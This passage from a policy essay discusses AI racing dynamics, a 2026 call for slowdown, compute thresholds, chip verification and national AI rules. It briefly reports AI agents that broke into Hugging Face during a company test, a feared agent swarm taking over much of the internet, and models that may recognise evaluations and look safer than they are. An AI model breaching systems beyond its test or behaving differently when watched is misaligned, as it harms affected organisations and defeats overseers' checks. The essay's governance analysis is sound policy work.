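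Employees' beliefs are weaker evidence than test results, but employees have seen models that outsiders haven't. Keeping a model internal would also leave some of the danger in place. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a company's own test, so banning their public release would not have prevented the breach. Somebody would have had to stop the test or insist on a safer environment before it began.

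Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers a review of models before the company deploys them internally, which is early enough to prevent some accidents of this kind. The report lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. Reviewers may therefore have to base their decision on results that make the model look safer than it is.

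## What an international agreement on catastrophic risk would require

The best argument that only international regulation can contain catastrophic risks is the limited reach of companies and national governments. A company that holds back a risky model can't make its rivals do the same, and a country can restrain only its own companies.

### Why each country might race

Suppose countries A and B must each choose between racing to build more powerful AI and holding back until they can make it safe. The numbers in this table are invented, and each pair gives the value of an outcome to A and then to B.

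| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A races | 8, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Hardin's pasture has the same structure when there are only two herders, and Wiesner and York saw a similar trap in the nuclear arms race.

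A better guardrail at one company doesn't change A's decision to race. Suppose the guardrail makes every outcome 1 point better for A. If B holds back, A gets 9 by racing and 7 by holding back. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 2 by holding back. Racing is still better for A in both cases.

The 8 is the hardest number in the table to defend, because an AI system that escaped control would also hurt the country that built it. If that danger reduces the value of racing alone from 8 to 5, each country does best by holding back if the other does too, and races only if it expects the other to race. They then need reassurance more than penalties, and inspections or even a reliable way to talk might be enough.

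The right number depends on how likely an accident is, but leaders act on their own estimate of that likelihood. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while China's president, Xi Jinping, has said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). A leader who thinks the danger is exaggerated will choose as if the number were 8.

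If engineers found a method for making powerful AI safe without losing time, racing would be much less dangerous, and both countries would have reason to use the method without a treaty. The race argument is strong today because making AI safe takes time that a rival can use to get ahead.

### The call for a slowdown

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, and thought the world lacked both kinds.

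Amodei then called for slower progress in September. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe had they been more capable. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. The second is legally awkward because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on, and Amodei thinks parts of it need government support.

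ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked several possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Requiring tests before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argued that a country would give up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

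The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Elon Musk also supported the call, but Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Because a leader can gain from a slowdown that keeps its rivals behind, the objection is a good reason to let somebody else set the pace, though not a reason to think the pace is safe.

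Scher and his co-authors want a full pause, which Amodei still rejects. In his November essay, he calls it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

### The parts of an agreement

To halt or slow AI development, states have to define what they are restricting, set a measurable threshold, check on one another and penalise cheating. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list 35 measures that could help. They grade 15 as facing no technological hurdles, 12 as needing significant effort and eight as lacking a working prototype. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, and they describe the grades as preliminary. They conclude that most plans for a halt rely on some of the least developed measures.

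#### What the agreement restricts

A ban on using AI to make biological weapons is fairly easy to define, because a treaty already bans the weapons. A limit on AI that improves itself is much harder to define. An engineer who asks a coding agent to repair a training program is using AI to improve AI, and so is a company whose agents design its next model with nobody watching. The agreement would have to draw a line somewhere between them, and engineers would have to find a way to measure how much of the research people still do.

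Barnett and his co-authors also consider banning research into more efficient training methods. They give this a medium grade, although the difficulty is only partly technical. The same mathematics might make a dangerous model cheaper to train and a medical model cheaper to run.

#### A threshold somebody can measure

The usual candidate for a limit is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Companies can measure it, and inspectors can estimate it from outside. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. The EU uses 10²⁵ operations to identify the most capable models. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth as much, and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Two ordinary servers can hold that many chips, so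 monitoring would cover university laboratories as well as the largest companies.

Toner points out that a given level of AI ability gets cheaper to reach over time, so a fixed compute threshold would soon be out of date. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, two years into an agreement, a developer could stay under the threshold and train a model that would have needed eight times as much compute when the agreement began.

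Amodei compares his speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles, and those treaties had a similar weakness. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not warheads, and both countries went on fitting several warheads to each missile. An AI agreement would therefore need a body that could lower the compute threshold quickly, or a second threshold based on what models can do. Barnett and his co-authors give compute thresholds a high grade and capability thresholds a medium one.

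#### Checking on the other side

Inspectors would first have to know where the AI chips are. Only a few dozen factories make the most advanced ones, so governments could track shipments from the factory and visit data centres to count what arrived. A site with 100,000 such chips uses well over 100 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide. Barnett and his co-authors see no technological hurdle to any of this, although chips sold before the tracking began would be harder to find.

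A chip could also help prove its location. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so a chip that responds to a server within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away by cable. Barnett and his co-authors gave location tracking built into chips their lowest grade in July 2025. That December, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. An agreement would need a version that a hostile owner couldn't fake or turn off.

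Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because a data centre used to answer customers' questions looks much like one used to train a banned model. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was working on. The developer would keep a log of its training, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the work to check that the log matched the records.

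Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. Suppose a country secretly uses 2% of the chips in its declared data centres for a banned project. If inspectors choose 150 chips at random, the chance that they find at least one used for the project is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. But this assumes that the records are accurate and that there are no undeclared data centres.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND, describes six ways to check compliance that could back one another up. Some use security features in AI chips or devices attached to them, while others rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues warned that developers had not yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices. Outside evaluators could work inside AI companies now, and Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. One company's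 voluntary policy could therefore become part of how states check compliance with a treaty.

A ban on making new advanced chips would avoid much of this difficulty, because rivals could see whether the factories were running without learning what any chip was computing. But it would also stop production of chips for harmless uses, and it wouldn't restrict chips that already exist.

#### Making cheating costly

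As with the herders' fines, a smaller penalty would be enough if detection were better. States could cut off a cheating country's supply of chips or chipmaking equipment, impose trade sanctions or abandon the agreement themselves.

Detection also has to be fast. Nuclear inspectors aim to detect within about a month if a country diverts plutonium or highly enriched uranium that it could put straight into a bomb. If a country could gain a decisive lead in AI before anyone noticed, sanctions would come too late. Remote switches that disable chips might act faster, but an attacker could misuse them, and few governments would accept a switch that a rival controlled.

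Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that, instead of relying on a treaty, states deter one another from destabilising AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. States would not have to negotiate a penalty, but each would still need to know what the others were building, and a mistaken attack on a data centre could start a war.

### Rules between the product and the treaty

The claim leaves out every level between a company's product and an international agreement. By December 2026, several governments had rules for the most capable models.

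| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires or promises | What happens if they don't comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with duties since August 2025 | Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable | Testing, reducing serious risks, security, incident reports | Since August 2026, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
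| EU code of practice | Companies that sign | A detailed way to meet those duties | They have to show that they comply in another way |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | A published safety plan, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
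| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers of the most advanced models | A published safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeated violations |
| White House accord, since September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, outside evaluation, a board committee | No legal penalty |

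EU law goes furthest, because it obliges companies to reduce serious risks as well as describe them, and the European Commission can order a model off the EU market. A Chinese developer that offers one of the most capable models there has the same duties as an American one, so rules tied to access to a large market can spread abroad without a treaty, as Hopkins suggested for DNA screening. The code of practice is voluntary. In 2025 Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but the underlying legal duties still apply to both companies.

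The EU law exempts military and national security uses. Most of its duties apply only if a company offers a model in the EU, so it may do little about a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratories. California's law is more relevant to the Hugging Face breach because it requires the largest developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But a $1 million fine is only 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and a smaller share for the leading developers. Neither California nor New York limits how capable a model can be or how fast a company can improve it.

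The White House accord, which Panjabi found too weak, dates from 29 September 2026. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give the staff who oversee the models enough authority. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no one announced a way to enforce these promises, which Trump called "morally binding". The promises could still have some effect, since a company that breaks a public promise may lose customers. But they don't solve the problem in the payoff table, because a company that breaks its promise to get ahead keeps the lead.

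The vice president has praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). An executive order from June likewise makes it voluntary for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before its release, and it explicitly rules out compulsory licences. In August the White House declined to publish how it would vet those models (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*), so outsiders can't tell what would make a model fail.

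Congress could replace these promises with law. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of self-improvement, and control the overall pace. Duball reports that Trump opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. A class action over the Hugging Face breach may show whether existing law makes OpenAI responsible for what its agents did. None of this needs China's consent, although fear of losing to China is one of the main arguments against it.

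### Diplomacy in 2026

All 193 members of the United Nations took part in its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), governments consulted beforehand ranked building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many governments seem to worry more about being left out of AI than about a catastrophe. The UN's scientific panel presented its first report but deliberately made no policy recommendations. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027 but so far has no mandate for a third session.

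The United States and China are also building separate groups. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement that favoured growth in AI. The American group also works on securing the supply of chips and minerals, which would matter to any agreement that relied on tracking chips. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and plans to base in Shanghai.

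During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits, with a round due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The channel would not restrict either country, but if the true value of racing alone is closer to 5 than to 8, being told that an incident was an accident could stop each side from assuming the worst.

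A limit on computing power would affect the United States and China very unequally. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. If both countries froze their computing power, the United States would therefore keep its five-to-one lead. Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping export controls on chips, which would keep China behind. The United States could use the controls as a bargaining chip, but they also give China a reason to suspect that a safety agreement is meant to hold it back.

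#### Lessons from weapons and disease

There is some good evidence for Robinson and Üzümcü's argument that the world has governed global risks before. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Treaties and inspections are part of the reason, along with American security guarantees and the difficulty of making bomb material.

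The treaties on biological and chemical weapons show how much verification matters. The 1975 ban on biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme after joining it. The later ban on chemical weapons has inspectors, who by 2023 had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. Syria still used chemical weapons after joining, so inspections helped a great deal but didn't guarantee compliance.

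Disease control is a less useful precedent for the AI race. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox by 1980, although they were rivals in almost everything else. But a country has a reason to vaccinate its people even without an agreement, because vaccination protects them whatever its neighbours do. It gets much less protection from slowing its AI research alone, and it may fall behind.

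### Objections to an agreement

Verification could become extremely intrusive. The measures that Barnett and his co-authors consider include tracking where important researchers are and whom they work for, monitoring their computers, and limiting sales of powerful home computers. They acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand international authority over AI, but argue that controlling dangerous systems after they spread would require far more intrusion, so watching a few important inputs now could reduce the total intrusion. This argument is convincing for giant data centres, which are few and easy to find, but much less so for researchers, because a government that tracked them to enforce a treaty could also use the information against its critics.

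An agreement could also concentrate power. Whoever controls the large data centres could favour friendly companies or governments, and a freeze would leave countries with few chips dependent on those that already have them. Supporters answer that an uncontrolled race could concentrate power even more by giving the winner technology that nobody else can match. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't make every agreement acceptable. States could limit the danger by designing inspections to reveal only whether a rule has been broken, and by letting several countries check the equipment.

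Treaties are also slow. Countries spent about 12 years negotiating the ban on chemical weapons, and it took effect in 1997, more than four years after they finished. Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents covered only the following 6–12 months.

States can agree faster when they limit a treaty to what is easy to verify. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had argued for years about inspecting underground tests, so they left those out. A quick agreement on AI would probably also have to start with what rivals can observe from outside, such as new chip factories and very large data centres. It would leave out much that matters, but it would give engineers time to develop ways to verify the rest.

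### Which risks need states to agree

States most need an agreement when a country would lose a lot by being cautious alone and gain little protection. The race to automate AI research is the clearest case. The United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so those two could slow the race for a while without waiting for the other 191 UN members. The agreement would have to include more countries as others caught up or as training became cheaper.

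Controlling open-weight models with dangerous abilities also requires cooperation between the countries whose developers can make them, since anyone can download a model from abroad. That agreement would only delay the spread of such models, for the reasons Toner gives. Because company guardrails and consumer law will not restrain an army, states would also have to agree on military uses of AI or deter one another.

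Countries can reduce other catastrophic risks much further on their own. A government can require DNA sellers to screen orders, make hospitals install software patches, and prohibit poorly isolated tests like the one behind the Hugging Face breach. Each measure protects people even if another country does nothing, although treaties could reduce the remaining risk.

Even an agreement that stopped the race would leave the AI systems themselves unchanged. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't yet have done much with the extra time. He now thinks an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, an agreement would give engineers more time, and any gain in safety would depend on what they did with it.

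## How a wrong label misdirects money, people and responsibility

What engineers did with extra time would depend partly on labels, because companies, foundations and governments mostly organise budgets and jobs by type of work. Calling a risk "technical" or "a matter of governance" can misdirect effort in at least four ways:

- *Matching*: people improve the part of a safeguard that fits the label, even when another part has more room for improvement.
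- *Orphaned work*: measures that fit neither label have no owner.
- *Waiting*: engineers and officials each expect the other side to go first.
- *False completion*: people treat a passed test or a signed pledge as a solution.

The evidence for all four comes mostly from case histories and studies of researchers. Nobody has compared what people did under one label with what they would have done under another.

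### Improving the part that matches the label

The guardrail in the earlier example stops 90% of harmful attempts where it applies but covers only 30% of them, so it reduces harm by 27% if nobody switches to an unguarded system. All the numbers here are invented. A funder who thinks of the risk as technical will pay for a better guardrail. Raising its success rate to 99% would be impressive engineering, because only a tenth as many of the attempts it covers would get past it, but it would reduce harm by just 29.7%. Doubling the coverage instead would reduce harm by 54%.

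Swapping the two starting values reverses the result:

| Starting point | Change | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stops 90%, covers 30% | None | 27% |
| Stops 90%, covers 30% | Success rises to 99% | 29.7% |
| Stops 90%, covers 30% | Coverage rises to 60% | 54% |
| Stops 30%, covers 90% | None | 27% |
| Stops 30%, covers 90% | Success rises to 60% | 54% |
| Stops 30%, covers 90% | Coverage rises to 99% | 29.7% |

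The lower number can improve more. A success rate of 90% can rise by a factor of only 1.1, while coverage of 30% can rise by a factor of 3.3. Deception seems closer to the lower half of the table. A law could require every developer to train its models against deception, but that would spread a method whose results nobody can fully trust yet, so research is probably the better investment for now.

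Costs matter as well. If improving the first guardrail to 99% costs $1 million and doubling its coverage costs $20 million, the engineering work gains 2.7 percentage points per million dollars and the wider coverage gains only 1.35. Engineering is also the better choice when just one company's model has a dangerous ability, because coverage is already close to 100% and improving the guardrail from 90% to 99% removes nine-tenths of the remaining harm.

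Research on explainable AI, which tries to show people why a model reached a decision, may be a real case of matching. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field built technical methods on the assumption that explanations help people work with AI. Later experiments found that explanations can make people rely too much on a system and make worse decisions. More work on the explanations would not necessarily have fixed that.

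But the label was hardly the only cause. One researcher told Bo and colleagues that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had lost the grant for a $300,000 study of human participants. Someone with a small budget would choose the computational work regardless of the label.

### Two research communities

Researchers who study harm from AI have divided into two camps. AI ethics deals mostly with fairness, accountability and the effects of systems already in use, and AI safety with making AI reliable and controllable, including much more advanced AI. If the camps rarely work together, safeguards that need both may be weaker.

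Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 for keywords typical of each field, then had a language model discard irrelevant papers. In the remaining 6,442 papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field.

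Roytburg and Miller also write that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the links between the camps, which would make contact very fragile. But their detailed results give that figure for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes from one camp to the other. When they shuffled the camp labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. So the concentration exists mainly because a few authors have many co-authors, and it has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics.

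Other results in the same study also suggest a milder split. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both camps. At most five steps of co-authorship connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, which is below the 21.5% expected by chance but above the 15.0% for pairs of two ethics authors.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines what papers in each field say about the other. The study collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and used a language model to score nearly all of them on how seriously they engage with the other field's positions and how far they bring the two fields' concerns together. It classed 95.4% as disengaged, meaning they scored low on both measures, while only 59 papers scored high on both.

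A paper can be disengaged in this sense without being hostile. A paper on measuring fairness in hiring software has no reason to discuss loss of control, and it would count as disengaged even if it cited some safety research in passing. About 40% of the safety papers and 25% of the ethics papers mentioned the other field, and only 32 papers tried to discredit the other field.

The scores are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves and at first agreed only moderately with the model, with agreement of 0.48 on one scale and 0.38 on the other. A value of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The values rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own judgements, so the final check was not fully independent.

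#### Which remedies each camp proposes

If present-day harms were mainly a technical problem, one might expect people who study them to propose mainly technical remedies. One of the two researchers read the titles and abstracts and gave each paper up to three labels for the remedies it discussed, without using a language model. The ethics papers received 4,480 labels, which fall roughly into four groups:

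| Remedies in ethics papers | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for fairness, explanation and robustness, mostly computational | 1,434 | 32% |
| Law, audits, liability, standards and other governance | 755 | 17% |
| Designing systems together with the people they affect | 290 | 6% |
| Everything else, such as tracing sources of bias or studying how people use AI | 2,001 | 45% |

Technical remedies therefore outnumber institutional ones by nearly two to one, or by about 1.4 to one if designing systems with affected people counts as institutional, but neither kind has a majority. These counts do not overturn the claim about present-day harms, but they give little support to the idea that guardrails are enough. Only 67 labels concern robustness and reliability, the group that includes resistance to jailbreaks.

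The safety papers fit the claim worse. About 7% of their 3,813 labels are in the categories nearest to laws and treaties, such as audits, limits on capability and safety cases written for compliance. If catastrophes are mainly a job for diplomats, safety researchers seem to spend most of their time on something else, though the labels undercount governance work because the scheme has no category for laws or treaties and papers about them had to go under other headings. Paper counts also reflect what researchers can publish, which may differ from what would reduce the danger.

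The distinction between safety and ethics is different from the one between technical work and governance. A new fairness metric is technical work on ethics, and a treaty on superintelligence is governance work on safety. Safety research also includes ordinary reliability problems, such as getting robots to cope with unfamiliar conditions, so much of it isn't about catastrophe.

Roytburg and Miller partly merged the two splits in the instructions they wrote for their language model. The instructions define AI safety as work on "technical challenges" and list AI governance under ethics. Their study can't be used to test whether people who worry about catastrophe prefer technical remedies, because that preference is built into the definition.

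### Work that neither side owns

A measure that needs both engineers and rule-makers can end up with no one responsible for it. Engineers may see it as a legal question and lawyers as a software question, so each group assumes the other is handling it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that problems can "fall through the cracks" when the two groups keep separate agendas, though they did not measure how often this happens.

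Conflicts between safeguards are a plausible example. Methods that reduce toxic language can make a model biased against marginalised groups. If one team is responsible only for toxicity and another only for fairness, the first will record a success and the second may not know why its results got worse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a second language model analyse the 163 papers not classed as disengaged, and it found this kind of interaction in only 2–3% of them. Six of the 163 discussed whether AI systems that are safe individually might be dangerous together.

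Those counts leave out the other 95.4% of the collection, where specialists may be doing the work. By the researchers' own labels, 66 safety papers are about failures of coordination between AI systems, so safety researchers are working on that problem, even if they rarely talk to the other camp.

Research on how AI affects people is a better-documented example of work that no field takes responsibility for. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative fields, and interviewed 17 of them. The technical researchers collaborated least across fields and saw less advantage in studying people than the sociotechnical researchers did. Yet researchers in every group valued such studies more than they practised them. Governance researchers need the results, and one said that "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet".

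Many engineers would rather build an automated benchmark than do research on people, and companies and non-profits often have no ethics board to approve such research. One manager at a non-profit gets around this by funding students at universities, which do have ethics boards.

The survey is limited evidence because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a single conference, and the people who agreed to an interview were probably already interested in studying human participants. Respondents also rated lack of time and money as bigger obstacles than doubts about the methods, and a better label would not provide the money for a $300,000 experiment.

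### Waiting for the other side

People who call the risk a governance problem will tend to start by negotiating limits, while those who call it technical will tend to start by developing inspection devices. But companies have little reason to build devices that no agreement requires, and governments hesitate to promise limits that nobody can check. If the devices would take three years to develop and the negotiations four, doing both at once would take four years instead of seven.

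The European Union has had a problem of this kind with the AI Act, whose duties for high-risk systems relied on technical standards that would show companies how to comply. The standards were late, and in November 2025 the European Commission gave this as a reason for proposing to postpone the duties. That doesn't prove a wrong label was to blame, since standards committees are often slow and many companies wanted a delay anyway.

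Waiting can be sensible when a rule would lock in a bad technique. Stix and Maas discuss the stronger argument that future AI may differ so much from today's that policy work should wait until things are clearer. In 2021 they thought few people held this view firmly, though they had no survey to show it. They were more worried that a perceived split between camps would become self-fulfilling, and that policymakers would start to treat researchers as rival interest groups.

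Scientists improved the detection of underground nuclear tests before diplomats agreed to limit them. In the late 1950s, negotiators could not agree on how to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. The Pentagon's research agency then paid for a large seismology programme, including a worldwide network of about 120 standard stations. The 1963 treaty still left out underground tests, but countries had much better science when they later negotiated limits on them.

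### Passing a test or signing a pledge

A passed test and a signature can both be useful evidence, but people easily read too much into them, taking the test as the end of a technical problem and the signature as the end of a political one.

Kroll and colleagues give the example of Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing added a new subsystem to the aircraft and argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety. But it worked differently in the MAX in important ways, so the tanker record didn't show that it was safe there. Nobody told the pilots about the differences. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

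An organisation can also change a test until it gets the answer it wants. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal stress test showed that its bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The bank changed the assumptions in its risk model. Rates rose, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years after the change.

Even an honestly run test can miss failures that would happen many times in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.5% of cases. It has about a 22% chance of getting through 300 independent trials without misbehaving, but it would misbehave about 5,000 times in a million uses.

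In July 2023, OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligence. It disbanded the team in May 2024. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received that share. Anyone who took the announcement to mean that the problem was well resourced would have been wrong.

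These cases show that false completion happens, but not how often, because writers on disasters choose cases that went wrong. Many aircraft parts pass their tests and then work well. Kroll and colleagues apply the lesson to AI by argument and example, and don't count how many companies mistake a benchmark score for safety.

#### Who gets the blame

Mislabelling can also put responsibility on the wrong person. In 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed a woman in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the woman. People are bad at supervising a machine that needs them only occasionally, because they lose track of what it is doing. Calling the death a driver's error draws attention to the driver's conduct and away from Uber's decision to rely on a driver for supervision.

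Kroll and colleagues expect the same with medical chatbots. If a chatbot recommends a harmful drug and a nurse misses the error, the hospital may blame the nurse. Human oversight counts as a governance measure, but it protects patients only if the nurse has the time, information and authority to overrule the software.

One recommendation is to use assurance cases, in which an organisation states a limited claim about safety, gives the evidence for it, and names who may challenge it. But these critics help only if the organisation has to listen to them. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, for example, engineers warned against launching in the cold, and managers launched anyway.

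### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present-day harms?

Some critics think labels also misdirect public attention. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If attention is limited, every warning about extinction might leave less of it for biased software or sexual deepfakes.

In three online experiments with 10,800 people, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI distract people from its immediate harms (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). According to DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities, the participants came from the United States and Britain. They read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.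 People were much more concerned about immediate risks than about existential ones, even after reading the warnings about catastrophic risk, and their concern about immediate risks stayed high.

That is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge. Hoes told the University of Zurich that people can discuss long-term risks without necessarily becoming less alert to present ones. But the experiments measured what people said after reading a few headlines, not how institutions spend time and money. A parliament can spend its time on superintelligence while voters stay worried about deepfakes, and a foundation that funds one cause has less money for others.

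The evidence from institutions' actions in 2023, when warnings about extinction first became prominent, is mixed. President Biden's executive order that October dealt with bias, fraud and jobs as well as dangerous models. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, after a grant of $570,000 over five years in 2021. But three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November covered subjects related to catastrophe. The organisers thought other forums suited the remaining harms better, which matches the division of labour in the claim.

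Talking about present-day harms may even help people who worry about catastrophe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They report that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern about AI, while warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public action. They want to mobilise the public, so they have an interest in finding a message that works. But the result fits the view in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that one concern about AI usually adds to another.

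Kroll and colleagues think that talk of hypothetical future AI draws attention away from how people, organisations and software interact in real systems. These surveys don't address that separate complaint, which could be true of engineers and regulators even if the public worries about both at once.

### Money and staff

Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of worldwide spending on AI risk into engineering and governance. Making one would be difficult because the result would depend on how accountants classified work such as testing. Reclassifying just three groups of measures as technical raised the technical share of the MIT list from 12% to 40%. The budget of the UK AI Security Institute could go under either heading, because the institute is a government body that employs many engineers.

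Estimates of staff numbers are slightly better. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical safety work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. On these figures, technical staff doubled in three years while non-technical staff grew five-fold.

The field has changed since then, and the numbers depend on which organisations he counted and on guesses about their size. They also leave out most people who work on present-day harms, such as content moderators, consumer regulators and hospital safety staff. Even an accurate count wouldn't show whether either type of work has too few people, because 500 may be too many for one task and far too few for another.

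A governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that "the safety groups have money and presence". This was one person's impression of a conference on safe and ethical AI, and it concerns the division between safety and ethics. It doesn't show how the safety groups split their money between software and rules.

### What labels are good for

No one can work on all 831 measures in the MIT collection, so people need to divide them up. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want more cooperation between the camps, but they still think separate agendas help researchers avoid arguments about values that they would never settle, keep their funding out of political fights, and concentrate on concrete goals.

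Specialisation can also produce much more work. Suppose an engineer can build four filters in a year or draft one good rule, and a lawyer can draft four good rules or build one filter. If each sticks to their own trade, they produce four filters and four rules. If each splits the year evenly between the two tasks, they produce only two and a half of each.

But a filter and a rule may be useful only as a pair. If the specialists never talk and only half of their work fits together, they produce two working pairs, fewer than the two and a half the generalists would produce if all of theirs matched. In this example, the specialists produce more working pairs if more than five-eighths of their work fits together. A little coordination between them may therefore help more than extensive retraining.

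Another good reason for labels is to make responsibility clear. If everyone is responsible for everything, people may do less, as happened in the experiments with teams of AI agents. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations with unusually good safety records that spread safety duties widely but make it clear who takes each decision. That requires assigning tasks to named people. An engineer can be responsible for a filter and an official for a licensing rule without anyone deciding whether sexual deepfakes are a technical problem.

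People can keep their specialities and still agree on what to do next. Stix and Maas describe how physical and social scientists in the 1950s and 1960s jointly opposed ballistic missile defences because they feared these would worsen the arms race. They agreed on concrete policies and built links with officials and with Soviet scientists, which helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. In nanotechnology, the field may have lost a chance to shape policy because of a public quarrel between experts in 2003. Two cases can't prove that cooperation made the difference, but the missile scientists did cooperate without first settling which discipline the problem belonged to.
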